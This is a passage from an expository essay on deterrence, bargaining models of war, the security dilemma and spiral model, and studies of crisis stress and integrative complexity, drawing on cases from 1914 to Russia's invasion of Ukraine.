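Suppose, for illustration, that a war against Iraq would do 1 unit of harm and failing to stop an Iraqi bomb would do 20. War is then worthwhile if the probability of a bomb is above 5 per cent. North Korea could do great damage to the United States and its allies with conventional weapons, so a war there might do 10 units of harm, which would raise the threshold to 50 per cent. In Debs and Monteiro's account, the attacks of 11 September 2001 made American leaders more worried about the consequences of an Iraqi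 bomb and less confident that they would get a warning in time.

Lake replied in the same exchange that there was little uncertainty, since nearly everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing banned weapons. He also found it puzzling that Saddam did not give way when war was almost certain. Debs and Monteiro answered that officials were not sure Iraq was rearming but could not rule it out. They accepted that both sides had misperceptions, but argued that the war could have happened without them.

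Debs and Monteiro's explanation of why the United States attacked Iraq and not North Korea is persuasive. Their claim that misperception was unnecessary is less persuasive, because it relies on a low expected cost of war, and the cost looked low partly because the administration had left out the occupation. If the true cost in the example was 8, the threshold rises from 5 to 40 per cent. Lake suspected that officials may have avoided a realistic estimate because it would have weakened public support for the war. The omission would then be a political calculation and not necessarily a delusion, although Lake still called it irrational. Debs and Monteiro also concede that a rationalist account cannot explain where preferences come from, including why the administration thought an Iraqi bomb would matter so much. Jervis made much the same point about deterrence theory in 1989.

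### Testing the models and adding psychology

The bargaining models are hard to test against single wars. In the example where *h* is 60 per cent, an outsider who knew everything A knew could say only that war had a 40 per cent chance. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that on Fearon's premises, explaining an individual war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Researchers can still look for conditions that make war more likely. Walt (1999), in *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?*, complained that they seldom did so carefully. He granted that mathematics makes arguments precise and consistent, but thought that recent formal work on security had yielded few new hypotheses and had mostly not been tested systematically.

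Much of the field nevertheless accepted the approach. Lake and Wan describe it as the established paradigm, found in widely used textbooks and applied to civil wars and terrorism as well as wars between states. They say the major challenge to it is doubt about whether decision-makers are rational. Some modellers have responded by including flawed reasoning in their models. Many others still assume that leaders are rational but examine their personal incentives, since a war that is bad for a country may still be good for the leader who orders it.

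Robert Powell, whose models helped establish the bargaining approach, saw a difficulty in adding psychology to it. In *Research Bets and Behavioral IR* (2017) he pointed out that behavioural research is about individuals, while the actors in most theories of international relations are states, ministries, parties or rebel groups. A theorist can give a state the biases of a person, but experiments on people only weakly support that assumption. The alternative is to build a theory out of individuals, which scholars have long tried to do, mostly without success.

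Suppose, for example, that experiments show most people overrate their chances in a contest. A cabinet of such people might be more overconfident than any of its members if they encourage each other, or less so if a sceptical general can speak up. We cannot tell which from the experiments. But research on individuals gives no better support to the assumption that a state behaves like one rational person, so Powell's point does not favour the rationalists by default. Lebow's histories at least address the step from person to government, since they trace how bolstering spread from leaders to their officials.

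## The spiral model and the case for reassurance

In the bargaining examples, a government that mobilises its troops shows that it is willing to fight, and its opponent asks for less. But the opponent may instead conclude that the government is planning an attack. In his 1976 book, Jervis contrasted the deterrence and spiral models of conflict, which differ on this point.

In the deterrence model, an aggressor wants more than it has and tests other states for weakness, so concessions encourage it to demand more. The usual example is the appeasement of Hitler in the 1930s. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe. Each arms because it fears the other, which makes the other more afraid, and the result is a dangerous quarrel that neither wanted. The usual example is the outbreak of war in 1914.

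| | Opponent is an aggressor | Opponent mainly wants security |
|---|---|---|
| **Stand firm** | It holds back | It becomes more afraid and arms |
| **Conciliate** | It asks for more | It becomes less afraid and can relax |

Deterrence suits an aggressor and reassurance suits a frightened state, but either policy does harm when used on the wrong opponent. An opponent's behaviour often does not show which kind it is, because both build up their forces, look for allies and call their actions defensive. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that British leaders misjudged Hitler partly because of their beliefs about the origins of the First World War. Their policy would have suited a Germany with limited grievances.

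### The security dilemma

The spiral model rests on the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before 1914 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct, because the British navy could still seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whether or not Britain had built it for that purpose.

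A simple game shows how two states that want only security can end up in an arms race. Each state chooses whether to arm, and the numbers are the payoffs to the state choosing the row.

| | Other side restrains itself | Other side arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 0 |
| **Arm** | 2 | 1 |

Let *q* be the chance that the other side restrains itself. Restraint is worth 3*q*, and arming is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*. A security-seeker therefore restrains itself only if *q* is at least one half. If two security-seekers each put *q* at 40 per cent, both arm and get 1, although mutual restraint would have given each of them 3. Neither reasoned badly, and each was right to expect the other to arm.

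Governments sometimes overlook the best outcome. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia did, and if both did. He recommended building, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would.

The threshold depends on how badly a state suffers if it shows restraint and its rival does not. If that outcome is worth 0.5 instead of 0, because the state is easy to defend, the threshold for *q* falls from one half to one third. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about trouble on the Continent because it had time to stop an aggressor after the aggressor's aims became clear. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, did not have that time, and claimed a right to intervene in its neighbours' affairs. By the same reasoning, some American analysts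 argued around 1960 that both superpowers would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack.

### Suspicion with and without bias

The game does not explain why mutual suspicion grows. Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) showed that an arms build-up can make a rational observer more afraid, even without psychological bias. His model includes uncertainty about what the other side wants and whether it is afraid.

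Suppose A is a security-seeker and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B is greedy, meaning that B would rather arm alone than have both sides hold back. A also thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B is a security-seeker that trusts A, and a 20 per cent chance that B is a security-seeker that fears A. B will arm if it is greedy or fearful, so A puts the chance that B will hold back at 60 per cent, and holds back itself.

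Then A sees B arm. B cannot be the trusting kind, and the other two kinds are equally likely, so the chance that B is greedy rises from 20 to 50 per cent. Since both of these kinds armed last time and probably will again, A now arms too. If B armed only out of fear, it will take A's new weapons as proof that its fear was justified.

The bias Jervis describes makes this worse. If A's leaders assume that their peaceful intentions are clear to B, they rule out from the start the possibility that B is afraid. When B arms, they conclude that it is certainly greedy, although an unbiased observer would put the chance of that at 50 per cent.

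American officials reasoned this way in 1949, when the Senate held hearings on the treaty that created NATO. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that a nation with no thought of aggression had no reason to fear the treaty, and suggested answering any nation that complained with a biblical verse about the guilty fleeing when no one is chasing them. On this view, a Soviet objection to NATO was evidence of aggressive intent.

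Jervis later added that this error is partly motivated, because leaders find it painful to admit that they have harmed others or given them reason for distrust. He thinks American officials were largely right that North Korea broke the two countries' 1994 nuclear agreement, but that they did not appreciate how far the United States had broken it too.

In his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd argued that although two security-seekers can become trapped in a spiral by mistake, most rational spirals involve at least one state that deserved suspicion. In the example, greedy states always arm and security-seekers only sometimes do, so greedy states make up a larger share of armed states than of all states. Kydd therefore thought that the Cold War probably owed more to Soviet expansionism than to a misunderstanding.

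A false impression may also be hard to correct. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that when states sometimes misread each other's actions, they eventually return to cooperation if the misperceptions are public but can become trapped in conflict if the misperceptions are private.

### Gestures that a greedy state would avoid

A frightened opponent needs a reason to believe reassurance, since a greedy state can also say it wants peace. Before the First World War, the German kaiser told a British newspaper that his navy was meant for use against Japan, but relations with Britain got worse. Kydd's answer was a gesture that a security-seeking state would risk but a greedy state would not.

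Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain a later version of his model, in which two states play the arming game twice and the first round can matter more or less than the second. A greedy state gets 3 from arming alone and 2 from mutual restraint, while a security-seeker gets the reverse. Suppose each side thinks there is a one in three chance that the other is a security-seeker. Suppose also that security-seekers begin with restraint, greedy states begin by arming, and in the second round security-seekers trust only a state that began with restraint. The table gives a state's expected total payoff over the two rounds.

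| Weight of first round (second = 1) | Security-seeker restrains first | Security-seeker arms first | Greedy state restrains first | Greedy state arms first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.87 | 1.27 | 1.80 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 4.67 | 5.00 | 3.67 | 6.00 |

Restraint in the first round identifies security-seeking states only when that round matters moderately, because then only they begin with restraint. If the round matters little, a greedy state also restrains itself, since it gives up almost nothing and can cheat later. If the round matters a great deal, even a security-seeker won't risk restraint.

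With these payoffs, the gesture works if the first round has between two thirds and twice the weight of the second. Kydd proved that two security-seekers can always find such a gesture, however much they distrust each other. But if each thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the other is a security-seeker, the weight has to be between 0.2 and 0.25. A government deciding whether to withdraw a division or scrap a missile can hardly judge the stakes that precisely.

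Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, doubt that suitable gestures exist in practice. Yoder and Haynes tested this by having 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play the game for small sums of money. A computer assigned each player to be benign or greedy, and players knew the probability that their partner was benign. Two benign players cooperated in the second round most often when the first-round stakes were moderate, as Kydd's model predicts. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves in the first round came from benign players, compared with nearly 85 per cent at the highest.

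But reassurance worked much less well than the model implies. When the chance of a benign partner was one in three, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round even at moderate stakes. These players had no history of hostility and knew the odds exactly, so distrust between real governments may be harder to overcome. Governments, though, can talk to each other and have years to build trust.

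### Opponents that are both greedy and afraid

The two models describe the opponent as either an aggressor or a frightened state. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, refined them by asking separately whether a state is greedy and whether it is insecure, since it can be both. He also argued that analysts neglect how military policy changes an adversary's goals and its view of the defender's resolve. An opponent that is both greedy and afraid is the hardest to handle, because a threat that restrains its greed may also increase its fear. Where geography and technology allow, Glaser prefers forces that can stop an invasion but not carry one out.

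A defender's choice between firmness and conciliation depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that standing firm against a frightened opponent does 5 units of harm through a needless arms race, while conciliating a greedy one does 20. Conciliation is then better only if the chance that the opponent is greedy is below 20 per cent. A government could therefore think a spiral is a much more likely explanation than greed and still reasonably stand firm. But if a needless arms race might end in nuclear war, raising the expected harm from that mistake from 5 to 80, conciliation is better as long as the chance of greed is below 80 per cent.

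A state that isn't planning an attack can also exploit conciliation. Jervis points out that if one side makes it obvious how much it needs cooperation, the other can threaten to withdraw unless it gets better terms. French president Charles de Gaulle did this successfully when he threatened to break up the European Common Market.

A state that correctly recognizes its adversary's fear may still be unable to reassure it. Japan wanted to dominate Asia in the 1930s partly because its leaders thought they needed the region's raw materials for a future war with the West. That is a security motive, but Jervis finds it hard to think of anything the West could have done to make Japan feel secure.

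### Lebow and Stein on the Cold War

Lebow and Stein recommended reassurance because they believed many challengers act out of need. If a challenger attacks because its position is unbearable, a defender may do more good by making that position bearable than by adding to the threat. They did not want defenders to give up deterrence altogether, since some opponents do look for opportunities to attack.

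In *Deterrence and the Cold War*, Lebow and Stein (1995) applied this to the superpowers, using declassified documents and interviews with Soviet and American officials. They distinguished the reality of deterrence from the strategy. The reality was that both sides knew a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, which made their leaders cautious. The strategy was to exploit that fear through build-ups, alerts and threats. Lebow and Stein thought the reality had helped keep the peace and the strategy had endangered it.

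The Cuban missile crisis is Lebow and Stein's main evidence that a little deterrence was enough. In 1962 the United States had about 3,500 nuclear weapons for a strike on the Soviet Union, which could have hit back with at most 350. Kennedy nevertheless secretly agreed to remove the American missiles from Turkey. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said later that no president would have accepted even thirty warheads landing on the United States. As in the earlier arithmetic, when war would be ruinous, a 1 per cent chance of resistance is enough to deter. Lebow and Stein therefore accepted deterrence theory's claim that fear of disaster deters, but rejected the belief that more weapons would make the other side behave better.

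Lebow and Stein argued that deterrence could do harm even when there was nothing to deter. In October 1973 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev hinted that he might send troops to Egypt, and the United States put its forces on worldwide alert. In their view, Brezhnev did not intend to send any troops, and the alert mainly angered and humiliated the Soviet leadership.

For a broader test, Lebow and Stein compared the nuclear balance from 1947 to 1985 with a measure of Soviet assertiveness based on a survey of scholars and former officials. The Soviet Union was most assertive in 1948–52 and 1959–62, when the United States had clear nuclear superiority. It was more restrained from about 1982 to 1985, when many Americans feared that Moscow had the advantage. They concluded that weakness had driven Soviet challenges more than opportunity had, and that the search for deterrence had "prolonged the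 cold war".

The pattern is good evidence that superiority alone does not restrain an opponent, but it does not show that superiority caused the challenges. The United States was also far ahead in the mid-1950s, between the two peaks. And build-ups sometimes followed Soviet assertiveness. Lebow and Stein themselves say that Kennedy's was partly a response to Khrushchev's threats.

The claim that deterrence prolonged the Cold War is harder to test, because it depends on what Soviet leaders would have done under a different American policy. Lebow and Stein have some evidence for it, since each build-up strengthened hardliners on the other side. Brezhnev's build-up, for example, helped Ronald Reagan win the presidency in 1980 and justify his own military spending. But Jervis doubted that more conciliation would have ended the conflict sooner. He believed that Soviet leaders saw a capitalist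 United States as hostile in itself, and would have kept trying to expand their influence as long as it remained capitalist and they saw opportunities.

### Sadat and Gorbachev

Anwar Sadat's visit to Jerusalem in November 1977 is the best-known example of reassurance by a single dramatic act. He was the first Arab leader to visit Israel officially, and he told its parliament that Egypt accepted Israel's existence. Israelis had reason to be suspicious because Sadat had launched a surprise attack on them four years earlier. Their chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, warned publicly that the visit might be cover for another one.

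Sadat's visit to Jerusalem was costly in Kydd's sense. His foreign minister resigned over it, and Syria, Egypt's ally in the 1973 war, condemned him. A leader planning another war on two fronts would have been foolish to break with the ally he needed for it. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in March 1979, and Egypt regained the Sinai.

But Sadat's visit to Jerusalem came two months after an Egyptian envoy had secretly met Moshe Dayan, by then Israel's foreign minister, in Morocco to explore a settlement. Sadat may also have been ready for peace because he had learned in the 1973 war how hard Israel was to defeat. If so, reassurance made a deal possible after deterrence had made war unattractive.

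Mikhail Gorbachev's gestures required greater sacrifices over time. He paused Soviet nuclear tests from August 1985 to February 1987, which many American officials dismissed as propaganda. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that he and Reagan signed in December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. In 1989 he let the communist governments there fall.

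In *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, Greiner thinks the missile treaty would have been impossible if Reagan and Gorbachev had not come to trust each other. Kydd gives a similar explanation for the end of the Cold War: Gorbachev convinced even sceptics by making concessions that an expansionist would not have made.

Another obvious explanation is that the Soviet Union was running out of money. That does not rule out Kydd's explanation, since in his 1997 model weak states, and states that find arms races expensive, are especially likely to signal by holding back. But a greedy state in financial trouble might also have cut its army and waited for better times. Giving up Eastern Europe is stronger evidence of changed aims, because Moscow could not expect to get it back.

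### Seeing the other side's view

If leaders don't realize how threatening they appear, imagining the opponent's position might help. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this on members of the public in *Perspective-Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024), using parallel survey experiments in the United States and China. In both countries they found patterns of thinking that fitted the security dilemma. Asking people to take the other side's perspective helped less than many scholars had assumed, and it could backfire when people felt that the other country threatened their identity or goals.

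This makes sense if seeing the other side's perspective is not always reassuring. An American who imagines how Taiwan looks from Beijing may notice China's fear of encirclement or how badly China wants the island. Only the first makes conciliation look safer.

People also differ in how they respond to the same gesture. In a study of American reactions to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Sun Rathbun found that the people most likely to change their view of Iran were those who had needed reassurance least. In Kydd's model, a convincing gesture should make all observers more trusting, whatever their initial views, but here the gesture increased their disagreement.

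### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Scholars have used all these ideas to explain why Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. John Mearsheimer had blamed Western policy since Russia seized Crimea in 2014. He argued that NATO's eastward enlargement, and especially its 2008 declaration that Ukraine would one day join, threatened a vital Russian interest. In July 2022, Stephen Walt described the problem as a security dilemma in which Western governments knew they did not plan to attack Russia and failed to see why Moscow might not believe them. Some evidence for this view comes from a 2008 message in which William Burns, the American ambassador in Moscow, warned that Ukrainian membership was the brightest of red lines for the whole Russian elite.

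Others see a failure of deterrence, as Liam Collins and Frank Sobchak, two retired American army officers, argued in 2023. Russia had faced only limited penalties after its war with Georgia in 2008 and its seizure of Crimea. In December 2021, with Russian troops massing on the border, President Joe Biden threatened severe economic sanctions but ruled out sending American troops to Ukraine.

Robert Person and Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Moscow, rejected the spiral explanation in *What Putin Fears Most* (2022). They argued that Vladimir Putin felt threatened by a successful democracy in Ukraine, which might encourage Russians to want one too. If so, a promise to keep Ukraine out of NATO would not have satisfied him. Putin's own essay of July 2021, in which he called Russians and Ukrainians one people, also suggests aims that go beyond security. When Finland applied to join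 NATO in 2022, he said its membership posed no immediate threat, although Finland shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia.

Paul D'Anieri, who has written a history of relations between Russia and Ukraine since 1991, combines these explanations. He finds that there was a real security dilemma, but also that Russia never fully accepted Ukrainian independence. His account resembles Glaser's case of an opponent that is both greedy and afraid, and it seems to fit the evidence better than either of Jervis's models alone.

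Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a poor test of rational deterrence theory, because the United States had ruled out its most severe threat, which was to fight. Putin could correctly expect it to stay out and still badly misjudge the war, since he seems to have thought Ukraine would collapse quickly. Many Western analysts thought the same, so his error is weak evidence of bias.

The West did not fully try reassurance either. In December 2021 Moscow demanded a legal guarantee that NATO would not expand further. The United States and NATO refused, but offered talks on missiles and military exercises. In September 2022 Reuters reported that Putin's envoy had told him as the war began that he had a provisional deal to keep Ukraine out of NATO, and that Putin had rejected it. Reuters cited three people close to the Russian leadership; the Kremlin denied the story. If the story is true, fear of NATO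 alone does not explain the invasion.

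## Measurements of stress and time pressure in crises

Threats and reassurances work only if leaders can take in a signal and reconsider. Several critics of deterrence theory doubted that leaders can do this in a crisis, when they are frightened, tired and short of time. Historians often infer such strain from the bad decisions it is supposed to explain, which makes the argument circular. Since the 1960s, researchers have looked for separate evidence of this strain in leaders' messages and in experiments on volunteers.

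### What stress should do

Psychologists expect performance to rise with stress up to a point and then fall, so a graph of performance against stress would look like an upside-down U. A bored official may skim a warning, a worried one may read it twice, and a panicking one may not finish it.

George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, accepts that moderate stress improves decisions and acute stress impairs them, but thinks this curve has limited practical value. The turning point differs between people and between tasks, and a group of advisers can shift it. This variation also makes the curve hard to refute, because one can say that a cabinet was under moderate stress whenever it decided well and acute stress whenever it decided badly.

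According to George, leaders under acute stress overlook options and fall back on whatever worked before. They think in stereotypes, resist information that challenges their beliefs and decide too soon. They pay less attention to distant consequences. They also tend to believe that they have few choices but that the opponent could still prevent a disaster.

A shorter time horizon alone could make a deterrent threat fail. Suppose the base challenger, which gains 10 from success and loses 20 if it meets resistance, would get the gain at once but suffer the loss months later. If it puts the chance of resistance at 40 per cent, it expects to lose 2 by attacking and holds back. If stress makes it count the later loss at half its size, it expects to gain 2 and attacks.

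Some leaders break down. George mentions Stalin's temporary depression after the German invasion of 1941 and the near collapse of the British prime minister Anthony Eden after Suez in 1956. A high official in the Kennedy administration told him that two important members of the president's advisory group became passive during the Cuban missile crisis and could not do their jobs. Their colleagues noticed and took over. George also worried about less visible damage, because nobody steps in to correct it.

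### The messages of 1914

In *The 1914 Case*, Holsti (1965) looked for these effects in the published diplomatic documents of Austria-Hungary, Germany, Russia, France and Britain. He divided the weeks from 27 June to 4 August 1914 into twelve periods with about equal amounts of text, so the last periods covered much less time than the first. Coders recorded how often leaders treated time as a factor in their decisions and how they described the choices open to each side. Holsti reported a coder reliability of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In several tests, he compared the periods up to 28 July with the later ones.

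George quotes Holsti's later summary of the findings. As stress increased, governments sent far more messages, and time pressure became more prominent in them. Leaders concentrated on immediate consequences and often disregarded information that did not fit their expectations. They saw their own options and their allies' as few and shrinking, but thought their adversaries were fairly free to choose. The kaiser, for example, telegraphed the tsar that the tsar could still avert the disaster, and wrote privately that Russia's measures forced Germany to mobilise too.

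Clear-headed leaders might have written much the same in 1914. Time really was running out, and some options had closed. Russia's generals had no plan for mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone, and the German chief of staff told the kaiser that he could not redirect the whole offensive to the east. Telling an opponent that it has the last chance to avoid war is also one of Schelling's commitment tactics. Holsti considered whether the leaders were writing for effect, but found that the most private documents did not differ materially from the rest. This makes that explanation less likely, though the leaders may still have been describing their situation accurately.

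Better evidence of distorted judgement is that leaders increasingly feared a sudden crippling blow in the final week before the war, though no state in 1914 could deliver one. The kaiser insisted on bringing his fleet to Kiel because of five Russian torpedo-boat flotillas, although the Russian Baltic fleet was no match for his own. This fear makes waiting seem dangerous, so a threat meant to deter an attack may instead hasten it.

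Winter (2003), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, found that British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents from 1914 accentuated the language of power when reporting the other side's statements and toned it down when reporting their own side's. This distortion would make an opponent seem more threatening, but people may do it even when they are not under stress.

### How to score a text

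To test whether stress contributes to war, researchers need to compare crises that ended in war with crises that did not. Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock made this comparison using integrative complexity, a measure of how many viewpoints or considerations a text distinguishes and how far it connects them. *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) describes the method, in which coders score each passage from 1 to 7, using even numbers for passages that fall between the levels in the table. In the table's invented examples, a minister discusses a neighbour's troops.

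| Score | Structure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One view only | "They have moved troops to the border because they want our province. There is absolutely nothing to discuss." |
| 3 | Two views, unconnected | "They may want our province. On the other hand, our exercises may have frightened them." |
| 5 | Two views, connected | "They may want our province, or they may be afraid of us. More troops would guard against the first danger but increase the second." |
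| 7 | A general principle that explains several connections | "Each army treats the other's precautions as plans. That is why our exercises and their deployments feed each other, why talks stall after every reinforcement, and why a pause will last only if both sides can check it." |

Researchers choose at least five passages at random for each leader and period and average the scores. New coders have to practise until their scores correlate at 0.85 or better with an expert's.

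A leader with a low score can still be right. If the neighbour is about to invade, the minister in the first row understands the situation best. Suedfeld and colleagues note that Neville Chamberlain's reasoning was comparatively complex at Munich in 1938, and that Hitler, whose reasoning was not, outmanoeuvred him.

### Crises that ended in war and in peace

Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977), in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, scored diplomatic messages from five crises for integrative complexity. Complexity fell between the early phase and the climax in the two crises that led to war, those of 1914 and Korea in 1950. It held steady or rose in the Moroccan crisis of 1911, the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the Cuban missile crisis, which did not lead to war. The pattern is striking, but with only five crises, there is a one in ten chance that the two largest falls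 would occur in the two war crises even if complexity were unrelated to the outcome.

In *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity*, Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez (1977) later scored the complexity of UN General Assembly speeches about the Middle East from twenty of the years between 1947 and 1976. Israeli and Arab speeches became markedly simpler in the months before the region's major wars. *War Motives*, a set of University of Michigan slides, reports a comparison of nine pairs of crises, in which complexity was again higher in the crises that ended peacefully.

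In *Changes in Integrative Complexity Prior to Surprise Attacks*, Suedfeld and Bluck (1988) studied nine twentieth-century crises that ended in a surprise attack. The attackers' integrative complexity fell between three months and two to four weeks before the attack. The victims' complexity rose in the last weeks, then dropped to about the attackers' level on the day of the attack. The rise fits the part of the stress curve where stress improves thinking, since a government that senses danger has reason to think harder.

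*The integrative complexity of the heads of government* (Morrison, 2023) reports a much larger test. Morrison used a computer program that approximates human scoring to rate 1.3 million paragraphs by 95 American, British and Soviet or Russian leaders. These scores were combined with records from the International Crisis Behavior project, a large catalogue of crises since 1918. There was enough text for 142 of the 175 crises that involved these countries.

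| Question | Estimate | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Does low complexity precede a crisis by two months? | −1.07 | p = 0.010 |
| Is complexity lower in crises with a violent trigger? | −0.07 | p = 0.03 |
| Is complexity higher when the threat is to national existence or of grave damage? | +0.11 | p = 0.01 |
| Does lower complexity go with a more violent response? | −0.81 | p = 0.04 |

The third result is awkward for the critics, because leaders facing the gravest threats should be under the most stress, yet their language was slightly more complex. The first is not clear evidence of crisis stress either, since the low scores came before the crisis began. The link with violent responses disappeared once Morrison controlled for the trigger and the gravity of the threat. A leader whose country has just been attacked may speak simply and fight back without the simple thinking causing the violence.

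Individual crises also show that complexity and war are only loosely related. The Berlin crisis that began in 1958 did not lead to war, and during it the Soviet leader's complexity scores were among the highest in the sample while the American president's were among the lowest.

Morrison's 2024 dissertation, *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence*, considers two hypotheses that match the two sides of the deterrence debate. The first is that leaders who think in complex ways may avoid war because they find compromises. The second is that leaders who think simply may avoid it because opponents believe they will not back down. The results favour the first, as lower complexity was associated with greater reliance on violence, more hostility and more deaths. But the results were not statistically significant for who started the violence, which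 a theory of deterrence failure most needs to explain.

Automated scores may also miss short-term changes. Suedfeld (2010), in *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology*, compared hand scores with those from a different program for statements that Georgia's president, Mikheil Saakashvili, made before and during the 2008 war with Russia. The hand scores followed the rise and fall in tension, but the program's did not.

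### Simple words and simple thoughts

Leaders choose their words for an audience. A government that wants to look firm may leave out doubts that it discusses at length in private, and one that wants to look reasonable may dwell on them. If simplification is only a matter of presentation, it should appear in public texts but not in private ones. Suedfeld and colleagues report that two studies found this difference and three did not.

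Attackers planning a surprise used simpler language, even though it would have served them to sound thoughtful and open to compromise. This is further reason to doubt that presentation explains everything. Stress can also simplify language when nobody is trying to deter anyone. The complexity of students' language fell when an experiment exposed them to noise, and in another study it fell as an examination approached.

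A harder problem is that a government's language may become simpler because it has already decided to attack and no longer needs to weigh alternatives. The sociologist Theodore Abel argued in 1941 that leaders make a calculated decision for war long before the fighting starts. If he was right, the fall in complexity that Suedfeld and Bluck found in the last three months before an attack may have come after the decision in many of their cases. To show that stress led to war, a researcher would have to date the decision independently and find that complexity fell first.

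The Cuban missile crisis suggests that a lack of options may also cause simple thinking, which reverses the usual claim that stress makes leaders overlook their options. Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld (1995), in *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis*, found that American leaders generally maintained moderate complexity. It rose as they recognised the problem and weighed solutions, then fell as options closed. It did not fall for John and Robert Kennedy, who, in Suedfeld and colleagues' account, were the only members of the group who knew of the secret agreement over the missiles in Turkey. Perhaps they were under less strain because they could see a way out, or perhaps they had more to weigh.

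### Volunteers under pressure

In a laboratory, researchers can decide who is under stress, so they know that the stress came before any change in thinking. They may ask volunteers to hold a hand in near-freezing water, or to give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of evaluators. *The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016), a meta-analysis of many such experiments, found that acute stress impaired working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between ways of thinking. This supports the claims about rigidity and overlooked options.

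The claim that stress shortens time horizons has less support. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) pooled 11 studies in which adults without a psychiatric or neurological diagnosis chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. The average difference between stressed and unstressed people was −0.18 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.57 to 0.20. That interval includes both zero and a moderate effect. An earlier meta-analysis had linked stress to impatience, but most of its studies did not compare people put under acute stress with an unstressed group.

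Stress does not reliably make people take more risks. In *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016) tested 120 people on two days, using either cold water to cause stress or a harmless substitute, and found that stress had no effect on their risky choices.

Time pressure has mixed effects on risk preference. In *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2024) gathered 213 results from 83 papers, covering 65,574 people. Time pressure increased the preference for risk in 38.5 per cent of the results and reduced it in 61.5 per cent.

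In Lebow and Stein's account, challengers attack to escape a worsening position, so choices between losses matter most to their argument. *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* reports four experiments in which people took more risks with losses under time pressure, as their argument requires. But *Tempus Fugit* reports two experiments in which people took fewer risks with losses under time pressure, and Belli and colleagues found that presenting an outcome as a loss reduced risk-taking under pressure.

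Time pressure may also weaken deterrence simply by causing random errors, since choices in several treatments of the four experiments were noisier under pressure. This can happen even if leaders have no taste for risk. Suppose that 90 of 100 leaders would do best to hold back and 10 would do best to attack, and that pressure makes one in ten of each group choose wrongly. Nine leaders then attack by mistake and one fails to attack, so the number of attacks rises from 10 to 18.

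Leaders may cope better than these volunteers did. They have usually had practice at making decisions under pressure, and those who could not bear it may have left politics. *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* (Kocher, Schindler and colleagues, 2019) examines such differences in the ability to cope. However, laboratory experiments do not reproduce the strain of going without sleep for a week while deciding whether to risk a nuclear war.

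### Careful decisions in crises

Detailed studies of governments at work suggest that leaders handle crises better than the theory of stress predicts. Michael Brecher, who directed the International Crisis Behavior project, and his colleagues examined cases including Israel in 1967 and 1973 and the United States during the Berlin blockade. George reads the project's first four volumes as evidence that the quality of decision-making in a crisis often improves or remains acceptable. The political scientist John Oneal also found careful deliberation under pressure. But Brecher's project had no direct measure of each leader's stress, so its researchers could not easily tell whether a cabinet had coped with acute stress or had felt only moderate stress, which helps decision-making.

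Decision makers can deliberate carefully without maximising expected utility. In *Strategy Choices of Foreign Policy Decision Makers*, Gallhofer and Saris turned the arguments in Dutch government documents from the start of the First World War into diagrams of options and consequences. The choices fitted a version of satisficing, in which a person accepts an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. This could make a challenger easier to deter, because one that finds peace good enough may never work out that attacking would leave it better off.

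The evidence on stress therefore gives the critics some support, mainly for their claim that leaders think less flexibly under pressure. It gives little support to the stronger claim that crises make leaders reckless, and the archival studies cannot yet show that simpler thinking causes wars. These findings do not refute Lebow and Stein's argument, because the need they describe builds up over months or years, whereas volunteers in the stress experiments hold a hand in cold water for a few minutes. Biases can also affect judgment without acute stress, as they seem to have done in the years when Israeli intelligence officers believed that Hamas was deterred.

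## Experiments on leaders and citizens

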